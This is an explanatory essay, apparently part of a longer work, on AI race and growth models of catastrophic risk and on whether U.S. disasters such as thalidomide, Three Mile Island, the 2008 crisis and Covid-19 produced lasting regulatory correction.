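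The chance of surviving forever is e^(−total risk), where total risk is the sum of the yearly risks over all time. Long-run survival is possible only if that sum is finite, so the yearly risk must fall towards zero fast enough to keep it finite. Because consumption equals A × x, the yearly risk declines only while consumption grows more slowly than (1 − α/β) times the growth rate of technology. If α is 1 and β is 2, a society whose technology improves by 2 percent a year has to keep its consumption growth below 1 percent a year.

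Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a society will choose enough restraint if the value people place on extra consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer. Faster growth then usually improves the odds of survival, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage and reaches a safe, wealthy future sooner. Stagnation is fatal in the long run, since a world that kept repeating the century after 1924 would go through the nuclear standoffs again and again until one went wrong. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may well be high.

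In this model, people become careful as they get richer, before any disaster happens. They can't correct course afterward, as the correction view expects, because the only disaster in the model is one that nobody survives. The curve still resembles overshoot and correction, but the early risk isn't strictly an overshoot, since it is the best choice for a society that is still poor and doesn't care much about the distant future.

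Risk never falls fast enough if people go on wanting more consumption almost as much as before. It can also fall too slowly if safety improves on a schedule that does not respond to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures divide the yearly risk by (1 + t)² after t years, while technology multiplies it by (1 + t) raised to some power. If the power is 0.5, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If the power is 1.5, the yearly risk still falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. A legislature that improves its rules at a fixed pace while AI accelerates would be in much the same position.

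In the 2020 version of the model, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk increases steeply with the size of the economy and safety research has rapidly diminishing returns. A long delay is dangerous even when long-run survival is possible. At a risk of 1 percent a year, a society that takes 50 years to start correcting has about a 39 percent chance of not surviving that long.

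All this assumes that the danger comes from living with a technology, but it may come from inventing it. If each invention carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, speeding up changes only when those risks are taken, while stopping avoids the ones still to come. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of faster growth on this kind of risk is ambiguous.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 version for tying risk to consumption. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the worst dangers are more likely to come from technology, and without the link to consumption the model gives little reason to expect them to fall. The 2024 equation makes risk depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it withstands his criticism. A harder problem is that the model has a single planner choosing x for everybody. In a forum discussion of the early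 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman pointed out that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also predicts that risk will eventually fall, unless a lack of coordination prevents it.

### A correction in months

Models of growth over generations are also a poor guide to a technology that might change beyond recognition in two years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models that shorter period. In the model, a regulator wants to keep the risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1 percent a month without delaying development so long that a rival catches up. Without any safety research, the most advanced system's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each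 halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the limit takes at least 17 months.

The regulator has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the rival is a year behind. If safety research is only about half as productive as assumed, no rule can fulfil both promises. If it is productive enough, a company can spend the first months on safety alone and then follow its original path with a smaller share of its growing computing power. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. They still show how a correction could fail for lack of time even when the resources for it are available.

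### Leading and following

Gan represents the rival only as a deadline. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts two rivals in the model and asks when each would deploy AGI. Write V for the value of a safe AGI, p for the chance that it is safe when deployed, C for what a catastrophe would cost each side, I for the leader's investment, and s for the share of the prize that goes to the follower. Then

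Lead = (1 − s) × p × V − (1 − p) × C − I

Follow = s × p × V − (1 − p) × C

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, because a disaster that ruins the world ruins the follower too. A developer is indifferent between leading and following when the two are equal. The catastrophe terms cancel, leaving

(1 − s) × p × V − I = s × p × V

V = I / ((1 − 2s) × p)

C has disappeared. A developer will deploy at the same value of V whether a catastrophe would cost a billion dollars or end civilisation.

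Suppose I is 1, p is 80 percent, C is 10 and the follower gets nothing. Each developer prefers to lead once V exceeds 1.25, but leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 3.75. At a V of 3, leading is worth −0.6 and following is worth −2, so a rational developer leads even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range, here from 1.25 to 3.75, the suicide region. If C rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 but the upper limit rises to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

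Tan concludes that a warning shot alone will not slow the race. It may convince both sides that C is larger than they thought, but C does not affect their choice between leading and following. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because a larger C then gives each a stronger reason to win. Tan also cites work by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner on a separate problem, in which people who take extinction seriously become more impatient and invest less in preventing it.

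The result depends heavily on the payoff from following, which assumes that the rival deploys. If neither side deploys, both get zero, and at a V of 3 that beats leading and following alike. Suppose that when one developer holds back, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. If the follower gets nothing, the developer should deploy only when

V > (I + (1 − q) × (1 − p) × C) / p

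The equation again includes the catastrophe, weighted by the chance that restraint works. The table shows how much this changes the numbers above.

| Situation | V needed to deploy if C = 10 | V needed if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is certain to deploy | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The rival deploys half the time | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| The rival never deploys | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| One planner decides for both sides | 6.25 | 51.25 |

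A warning shot therefore has a large effect if each side thinks the other might stop, but none if each is certain the other will continue. Tan argues that certainty is the realistic assumption once a race is under way. He contrasts this with a RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joel Kavner and Alvin Moon, which models the choice before the race begins and finds that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. A public disaster might be one of the few events that could make both sides doubt each other's determination at the same time.

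A warning shot can also change p. If developers conclude from a failure that their systems have a 40 percent chance of being safe instead of 80, the threshold doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, because the leader is less likely to win anything. This favors caution, though the change is modest if the prize is enormous. A developer whose own system failed might also come to trust its rival's system more than its own. It would then have a reason to let the rival go first, and a larger C would strengthen that reason.

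Other models of the race give more mixed results. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the chance of disaster. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor help in some circumstances.

### Making the developer pay

The catastrophe cancels because it costs both sides the same amount. Liability removes this symmetry. If the developer that deploys an unsafe system must also pay a penalty, B, its payoff becomes

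Lead = (1 − s) × p × V − (1 − p) × (C + B) − I

The follower's payoff does not change. Setting the two equal now gives

V = (I + (1 − p) × B) / ((1 − 2s) × p)

If C is 10 and the follower gets nothing, a penalty of 10 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75, and a penalty of 20 raises it to 6.25, where a planner acting for both sides would set it. In general, the penalty must be twice C to reach the planner's threshold, because the leader bears its own loss but ignores its rival's, and it gains nothing by avoiding a loss it would suffer as follower anyway.

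Nobody could pay a penalty of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and no court would be left to collect it. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system does no harm. In his equation, the developer pays only if the system is unsafe. A penalty can be much smaller if it is certain to be imposed. In the example, losing 4 for certain deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 20.

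Even a penalty far below twice C raises the threshold somewhat, and liability is most practical for disasters that society survives. Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also finds that liability after harm often works better than restrictions beforehand. But the penalty has to apply to both rivals. If American courts can punish an American company but nobody can punish its Chinese rival, the rival's threshold stays at 1.25, and the penalty may only cause the American company to lose the race.

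Sharing the prize is another way to change the payoffs. In the example, promising the follower 40 percent of the value would also raise the threshold to 6.25. Tan suggests doing this through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute very large profits from AI. Inspections help too, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind has time to be careful. But they may also lead the side that is behind to speed up near the end, when it can see that it is about to lose.

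Tan allows that a warning shot could slow the race if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability or share the prize. This is close to the correction view, because a legislature could make developers slow down after a disaster even though they would not do so on their own.

### Where parties would enter

None of these models includes voters, parties or a legislature. Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner all use a planner with one set of beliefs and aims, and Tan treats each side in the race as a single player. Party politics would change the quantities that the models take as given.

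In the learning models, everyone draws the same conclusion from the same news. If only one party's supporters raised their estimate of m after a disaster, policy would depend on who was in office. Some sectors might then fail to switch back even though they could, which would have the same effect as a larger k.

In the growth model, parties that disagreed about safety would alternate between high and low values of x. Because β is greater than 1, alternating is more dangerous than compromise. If β is 2 and x switches between 0.8 and 0.2, the average risk is 36 percent higher than with x held at 0.5. Politicisation could therefore raise the risk even if it left the average policy unchanged. If one party held office half the time and never let the yearly risk fall below some fixed level, total risk would be infinite however careful the other party was.

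Elections can also affect liability. A developer that sees a 50% chance of repeal before it would have to pay will count only half the penalty, so a legislature would have to set the penalty at four times C to get the effect of twice C. Parties competing to be stricter could also push B well above twice C, and developers would then hold back systems whose expected benefits outweighed the risk to everyone.

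## Case histories of disaster and reform

Voters and legislators, whom the formal models leave out, greatly influenced what followed four well-documented disasters in the United States. Birth defects from thalidomide, a sedative, led to a lasting law. After an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, existing reactors became safer, but companies almost stopped building new ones. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress passed sweeping reforms and later withdrew some. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and the two parties drew different lessons from it. Because American society survived all four disasters, correction could fail only at the later conditions of recognition, remedy and durability.

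### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The American toll was far smaller because Frances Kelsey, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug. But while awaiting approval, the manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors. The encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients took them in clinical trials. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported having babies with deformities.

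Kelsey's refusal mattered so much because the law was weak. The FDA explains that under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug unless the agency moved to stop it within 60 days. The FDA also had no power to enforce good practice in drug factories.

Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been trying to change this for several years. Drug companies opposed him, and EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* notes that Congress had seemed ready to block reform. In July 1962, Kefauver told the press what thalidomide did to fetuses, hoping to revive a bill that he later said was losing momentum. Both houses passed the final bill unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, about three months after Kefauver's warning and less than a year after the German manufacturer withdrew the drug.

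Under the new law, no drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it, and companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA now had 180 days to decide, inspected factories regularly and controlled the advertising of prescription drugs. It also had to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked.

Much of this had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it from pregnant women. The law also limited the sale of generic drugs as expensive medicines under new trade names, which had more to do with Kefauver's antitrust work than with birth defects. It best addressed the danger by ending the rule that let a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not object. Politicians used the disaster to carry out a plan they already had, as they did with Iraq after the attacks of 2001, but this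 time a good part of the plan suited the problem.

The law has lasted, and companies still have to win approval before they sell a drug. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported on the FDA's celebration of the law's fiftieth anniversary. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, quoted a predecessor who thought that only 1906 and 1938 had mattered as much in the agency's history, though the FDA is hardly a neutral judge of a law that gave it more power. Some economists have argued since the 1970s that requiring proof of effectiveness delays useful medicines and causes deaths. A correction can therefore last for decades and still be too strict in places.

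Thalidomide met all the conditions for correction. The victims were infants, doctors could trace the injuries to one product, and no party defended the old rules once the public knew about them. But correction also depended on Kefauver's earlier work on a drug bill. Without it, Congress would have had to write a bill while public attention faded, and might have settled for banning thalidomide.

### Three Mile Island

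The accident of 28 March 1979 began when the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators failed. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor and stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Steam poured out, and the operators, thinking the reactor had plenty of water, cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated and partly melted.

The Three Mile Island accident did almost no physical harm. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, about two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of roughly 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Federal experts estimated at the time that the releases would cause less than one fatal cancer over the lifetimes of everyone living within fifty miles.

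J. Samuel Walker's history, *Three Mile Island*, describes how NRC officials came to fear that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might burn or explode. Some of the agency's staff knew it could not, because there was no free oxygen for it to burn with, but their view did not reach the officials in charge. The chairman's public remarks set off a burst of panic, and residents crowded into banks to withdraw money in case they had to flee. The governor waited until 9 April to lift his advice that pregnant women and small children stay away.

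The accident was close to a near miss in its health effects, but it alarmed people because for several days neither they nor the experts knew how it would end. Public fear evidently depends on more than the number of people injured, and a quieter failure with the same radiation readings might have changed very little.

Reform began within months. A presidential commission under John Kemeny reported in October 1979. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* says that within nine months of the accident the industry had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise its own standards. The NRC tightened its rules on equipment, operator training, control-room instruments and emergency drills, and it placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Here too, part of the reform predated the accident, as the government had authorised the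 inspector programme in 1977.

Companies that ran reactors had reason to resist costly rules, but also to fear one another's mistakes, since another accident anywhere could turn the public against them all. That may explain why they policed themselves so soon. Political resistance came later. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives protest movements much of the credit for the industry's safety culture and describes how a Republican Congress targeted strict enforcement in the 1990s. The resident inspectors survived that period, and the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, written when 104 reactors were running, counts them among the main improvements. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and license reactors faster, which could loosen some of the rules that followed the accident.

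The NRC says the changes reduced the risk to the public. It was judging its own reforms, but they did address the causes that investigators had found, such as misleading instruments and poor training. For the operation of existing plants, Three Mile Island is a fairly clear case of society correcting course.

The effect on new plants is much harder to judge. The United States had aimed for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) blame the accident for halting the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifling innovation in nuclear physics. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths, 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide and $14 trillion in health costs. If the accident did cause losses on that scale, the reaction to it killed far more people than the accident itself.

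Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that the US nuclear industry was already in serious trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Of all the reactor cancellations in the United States between 1960 and 2010, 40 percent came before the accident. Nuclear power was struggling to compete on cost, and safety fears were only one of its problems. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, criticises the persistent belief that the accident caused a healthy industry to collapse.

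Companies made 40 percent of the cancellations before the accident, so the decline had already started, but that figure doesn't show how much the accident added. Some of the projects in the other 60 percent would have failed anyway. Stricter rules after the accident may also have made unfinished plants more expensive, in which case the accident contributed to those higher costs. The estimate of 2.3 million deaths comes from a working paper and describes a hypothetical country in which nuclear power displaced fossil fuels, which would have required cheap reactors as well as a calm public.

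Even if the accident caused only a tenth of those losses, it led to 230,000 early deaths. To decide whether the slowdown was an over-correction, we would have to compare that number with the deaths that accidents at the unbuilt reactors might have caused, not just with the harm at Three Mile Island. The slowdown would have saved lives overall only if accidents at those reactors had been far more frequent or deadly than past nuclear accidents. But if costs would have stopped construction anyway, there was very little over-correction.

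Much of the slowdown in reactor construction came from investors, electricity companies and local opponents, not from Congress, which never banned new reactors. These groups did not have to agree on a policy or justify it with evidence. Repealing a rule would not by itself have brought the investors back. Chernobyl then gave all three groups another reason to avoid or oppose new reactors, and researchers have measured its effect on nuclear construction across countries.

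### The 2008 crisis and the regulatory sine curve

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the government rescued the insurer AIG. Millions of Americans lost their jobs or homes in the recession. President Obama signed the main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure. The financial industry lobbied hard against it, and only a few Republicans in Congress voted for it.

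John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, expected much of the reform to erode. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he described a pattern he called the regulatory sine curve. He started from Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Banks can pay for years of lobbying over a technical rule, while the millions of people who would suffer in a crisis hardly know the rule exists.

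A crisis briefly weakens the banks' advantage because the public is angry, and an ambitious politician can gain by organising people who would otherwise do nothing. A reform passes, but then the anger fades and the banks regain their advantage. Regulators water down the detailed rules and enforce them weakly, and eventually the legislature wants to cut them back. Coffee thought that rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others, were especially vulnerable. Such rules restrict lending, and even groups that normally speak for investors may prefer easy credit.

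Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the pattern back to 1720, when the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares led Parliament to prohibit companies from forming without a royal charter. That ban lasted until railway promoters needed to raise large sums. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed laws on the sale of shares and separated ordinary banking from much of the securities business. Those laws stood largely untouched for about half a century. The retreat from Dodd-Frank began within a few years:

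| Part of the reform | What the Dodd-Frank Act set out to do | Position by mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Apply stricter oversight to banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Congress had voted to raise the level to $250 billion in stages, which would free about two dozen banks |
| Volcker rule | Stop banks from speculating in securities on their own account | Congress had exempted banks with under $10 billion, and regulators were proposing looser tests for the rest |
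| Bankers' pay | Discourage bonuses that reward dangerous risks | Regulators had drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 and adopted neither |
| Consumer protection | Create a bureau to police mortgages, credit cards and other loans | Congress had repealed its rules on car loans and exempted smaller banks |

The pay rules support Coffee's account best. Bankers had earned large bonuses for deals that later ruined their firms. In 2008 Citigroup lost $27.7 billion and still set aside more than $5 billion for bonuses. Dodd-Frank required regulators to change these incentives, but they yielded to the industry for years under Obama and abandoned the effort under Trump.

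Other parts of this case fit the curve less well. Coffee accepts that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, so some of the 2018 change corrected a mistake. He also considers the remaining rules clearly better than those in force before the crisis, so the 2018 rollback was only a partial return to where regulation started. Romano's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* traces the law's costly implementation to its political origins. If a law passed in a crisis is badly made, cutting it back may improve it. Coffee replies that legislators usually remove real flaws quickly and that the erosion continues afterwards.

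He can point to Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis. It had between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets when it neared collapse, and in 2018 Congress freed banks in that range from the strictest oversight. Five years later Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed and set off a run on other banks. The older rules might not have saved it, because it lost money on ordinary bonds when interest rates rose, a danger that the standard tests of the time largely ignored. But its failure showed that a bank of this size could cause panic throughout the banking system.

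Interest groups also don't always win as easily as the theory implies. Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small advocacy groups resisted the financial industry much more successfully than existing theories predict, partly because they had expertise. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compares banking with asset management between 2008 and 2018 and attributes differences in how strictly the two industries were regulated partly to what regulators believed regulation was for. If advocates and regulators can change the result, people can resist the tendency to retreat.

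The sine curve is also difficult to refute, because a law fits it whether it lasts eight years or a century, as long as somebody eventually weakens it. The 1962 drug law is a better test. Drug companies were organised and patients were scattered, yet the law's central requirement has survived for more than sixty years. Coffee's explanation of why some reforms last may cover this case. He argues that nobody could seek to repeal the rules on investment funds just after Bernard Madoff's fraud, because people understood both the crime and the remedy. Similarly, a parent can understand why a drug should be tested before a pregnant woman takes it, whereas few people have a sense of how large a bank must be to become dangerous.

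Party politics played a mixed role in the retreat. Congress passed Dodd-Frank on a nearly party-line vote, and a later Republican majority led the effort to cut it back, much as the politicisation view would predict. But the 2018 law had fairly broad support from both parties, and a House bill that would have repealed the Volcker rule failed in the Senate. Public inattention and persistent lobbying can weaken a reform even where the parties agree, and may do so more quietly.

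Coffee thinks Europe's reforms lasted better because control of the European Union doesn't depend on a single party or election. Its divided institutions took longer to adopt reforms after 2008, but also longer to undo them. A country with one powerful legislature can respond to a disaster quickly, but the next majority can reverse that response just as quickly.

### Covid-19

By May 2023 Covid-19 had killed about 1.1 million Americans. It was by far the deadliest of these disasters and impossible to overlook. Vaccines arrived unusually early, within a year, from a programme that a Republican president had started. Yet Republicans were considerably less willing than Democrats to take them.

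Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, tested whether party was associated with deaths. They matched the 2017 voter files of Florida and Ohio to records of people who died at 25 or older between January 2018 and December 2021. The matched data included 538,159 deaths, 258,470 of them during the pandemic. They identified each person's party by registration in Florida and by recent primary voting in Ohio.

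They then used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each county, party and age group would have died each week without the pandemic. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded that estimate. If a group was expected to have 100 deaths and had 126, its excess death rate is 26 percent. Comparing each party with its own past removes any earlier difference between the parties' death rates that would have continued unchanged.

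| Period | Republican excess | Democratic excess | Gap for voters of the same age and state, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get vaccines | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021, after all adults could get them | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 (6.0 to 9.3) |
| Whole period | 22.1% | 18.5% | 2.8 (1.6 to 3.7) |

The brackets show the 95 percent confidence interval that Wallace and his colleagues calculated for each gap. The parties' excess death rates did not clearly differ during the first year. Once every adult could get a vaccine, the Republican rate was 43 percent higher than the Democratic one. The gap was widest in counties where fewer people were vaccinated, and it nearly disappeared where vaccination was most common.

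Timing and geography both suggest that vaccination explains the gap between the parties, but they don't prove it. Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone had died of, and their records covered about 83.5 percent of American deaths. The gap came mainly from Ohio and was generally not statistically significant in Florida. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Party may also be a proxy for health, income or insurance, which could have mattered more when new variants spread in 2021. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* finds that ideology became a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, before the virus appeared.

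The size of the gap also depends on the method. *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an earlier version by Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, put it at 10.4 points after vaccines became available. The published figure is about a quarter smaller. In both versions, the gap opened only after vaccines were available.

County data give a different picture of the first year. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* finds that Democratic-leaning cities suffered first, but that between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. Both pictures can be true, because loose rules expose everyone in a county and so could raise deaths without opening a gap between neighbours of different parties. A vaccine mainly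 protects the person who takes it, so the two parties' death rates could diverge once their supporters made different choices about vaccination.

The parties' legislators also learned different lessons. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Republicans in more than half the states, urged on by voters angry about lockdowns and mask mandates, had passed laws that took powers from health officials. At least 17 states had banned vaccine mandates or passports, or made it easier to avoid vaccine requirements. Some of these laws took effect as hospital admissions in parts of the country reached their highest level up to then.

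State legislators introduced 1,531 bills to change emergency health powers between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, and passed 191 of them, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023). Sixty-five of the new laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health. Thirty laws, in 12 states, stopped cities or counties from taking particular measures. The first limits came only about a year after the first lockdowns.

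Some of the limits are easier to defend than others. According to an earlier count by the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), Utah limited how long emergency orders could last, and North Dakota required elected officials to approve some health officers' actions. Because unelected officials had closed schools and businesses for long periods, a person could support either limit and still want a strong response to the next pandemic. Tennessee went further and prohibited the governor and health officials from requiring Covid-19 vaccination, which rules out that measure in advance, regardless of how the disease develops.

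Supporters of these laws would call them a collective correction, because they think government overused its power and the new limits prevent that from happening again. Opponents think the same laws make the next pandemic more dangerous. By the time Congress voted in response to thalidomide, everyone agreed on what had gone wrong. After Covid-19, the two sides disagreed about whether the deaths or the restrictions were the harm that needed a remedy, so each side's correction was likely to look like a new mistake to the other.

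The division has outlasted the emergency. ASTHO, which represents state and territorial health officials, found that at least eight states considered bills on public-health authority in 2025, many of which it thought contradicted the evidence. The Association of Immunization Managers (2026) counted 497 vaccine-related bills in state legislatures in 2024 and 668 in 2025, including bills on both sides, and it describes the states' approaches as increasingly divergent. Vaccine policy therefore remains unsettled, whereas the drug law had become routine within a few years.

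Covid-19 is the strongest historical support for the politicisation view, since a huge death toll and an effective vaccine did not produce agreement. But millions of people had to take that vaccine, and lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, whereas rules for AI developers would require much less of ordinary people and might provoke less resistance. However, voters might have to trust experts about whether an AI system had caused a disaster, while anyone could see that the virus was killing people.

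### Missing cases

These four cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they are not evidence that a quarter of disasters lead to lasting reform. A longer list of well-known cases would not give the true proportion either, because reform helps make a disaster well known. Medical students, for example, learn about thalidomide largely because a famous law followed it.

Suppose a country has 100 serious technological disasters, and 20 lead to lasting reform. If historians remember 80 percent of those 20 but only 10 percent of the other 80, they will remember 16 disasters that led to reform and 8 that did not. Reform will appear to follow two disasters in three, when it actually follows one in five.

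The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, yet few people could name a federal law that resulted from it. When a smaller disaster changes nothing, such as a chemical leak that kills twenty people, the local newspaper may be the only record of it. To find out how often disasters lead to no reform, historians would have to start from a list of disasters compiled without regard to what happened next.

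Reforms that a disaster displaces are even easier to miss. Congress was preparing to regulate medical devices in the early 1960s. MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023) recounts that Congress set devices aside after thalidomide to concentrate on drugs, and did not pass a device law until 1976. People who credit thalidomide with the drug law should also count whatever harm unregulated devices did during the delay. A dramatic AI disaster could likewise lead legislators to act on one danger and neglect others for years.

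The verdict on a reform also depends on when it is written. A historian in 1975 would have listed the banking laws of the 1930s among the lasting successes, but Congress repealed a central part of them in 1999. Dodd-Frank would have looked much more successful in 2011 than in 2018. Because some reforms take half a century to fail, recent ones that haven't yet failed will tend to look more durable than they are.

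Each disaster happened only once, so case histories also can't show what would have happened without it. Kefauver might have passed a weaker bill in 1963, and electricity companies might have cancelled the same reactors. Detailed accounts can still make one explanation more plausible, as the early cancellations do for nuclear power.

A more serious problem is that historians can only study disasters that somebody survived, so every case they examine meets the first of the four conditions. The record can help people estimate the chance of recognition, remedy and durability after a survivable disaster, but not how often a new technology produces one that nobody survives. If such a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening this century, people who live through the century will find none in the record, just as they would if the chance had been zero.

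The nuclear near misses of the Cold War offer some indirect evidence, though people read them in opposite ways. Survivable disasters may be a poor guide to how people would respond to the worst ones. Kemeny's commission had months to question Three Mile Island's operators, and Congress could wait 22 months after Lehman failed before passing the Dodd-Frank Act. Even Covid-19, the largest of the four, left courts, legislatures and laboratories working throughout, and the response relied on all of them.

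## Statistical studies of disasters, laws and votes

Researchers can better estimate what would have happened without a disaster by comparing counts of votes and laws across many places and years, some with a disaster and some without. The best-known comparisons concern floods, shootings, fires and reactors, not AI, so each result needs a separate argument before it can be applied to a technology that is new to most voters.

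### From attention to learning

The political scientist Thomas Birkland did much of the early work on focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see which changed what Congress discussed. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and uncommon, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time.

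The amount of damage did not by itself predict how Congress would respond. Seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings, while hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Nuclear power already had organised supporters and opponents, so an accident gave both sides more to argue about.

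In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked when attention to a disaster leads to learning. In his account, a disaster draws attention, interested groups mobilise, people debate causes and remedies, and the government changes its policy. He looked for signs that the new policy came out of the debate, because a legislature can pass a law after a disaster without having learned anything from it. He also distinguished learning about policy from political learning, in which groups get better at winning arguments. For example, a party might learn to blame its opponents more convincingly, which would not help prevent the next disaster.

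Birkland's work describes a sequence of steps but doesn't give the odds of completing them. Major accidents are rare in any one field, and researchers have to judge whether a law reflects learning. AI also fits his definition badly, because the harm may be scattered across a whole country and a developer may know about a failure weeks before officials or the public do. As with earthquakes, experts are ready to explain an AI disaster. But AI also has a rich industry with reasons to dispute their explanation, which makes it seem more like nuclear power.

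### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters give their government a reason to prevent disasters. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief spending came after a disaster and mostly went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending paid for flood protection, training for firefighters, and plans for earthquakes and hurricanes.

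Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself in other election years, after removing nationwide shifts in each year, so a county on the Florida coast doesn't have to resemble one in Nebraska. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. On average, preparedness spending won it no votes, even though they estimate that each dollar of that spending prevented about $15 of later damage.

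They suggest several reasons. People may prefer a cheque to a share in a flood wall. Journalists cover rescues but seldom cover the training behind them. A flood wall may not prevent any damage until the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody sees the damage it prevented. Voters may also care little about the future, but impatience can hardly be the whole explanation, since more than $7 of the $15 comes within a single election cycle.

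The effect of relief on votes is harder to measure because officials do not hand it out at random. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier research that attributed nearly half of federal disaster relief payments to political considerations rather than need. If officials favour counties where their party is already gaining, relief will appear to win more votes than it does. Results from other countries are mixed too. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, notes that governing parties gained support after a German flood in 2002 and a Russian wildfire in 2010, perhaps because they had a chance to look competent, while other researchers found no effect.

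In the hypothetical winter blackout, voters who followed this pattern would reward a president who sent generators and money, but not one who had paid beforehand for inspectors to examine the grid's software. That is discouraging for any remedy that works by prevention. But most AI safety rules cost the treasury little, because developers and their customers bear the cost, and voters who dislike AI companies may be glad to see them pay. Healy and Malhotra also studied familiar hazards over many ordinary years. A new danger can make prevention popular for a while, as thalidomide did for drug approval, and an average over five elections would not reveal such a brief period.

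### Shootings and gun laws

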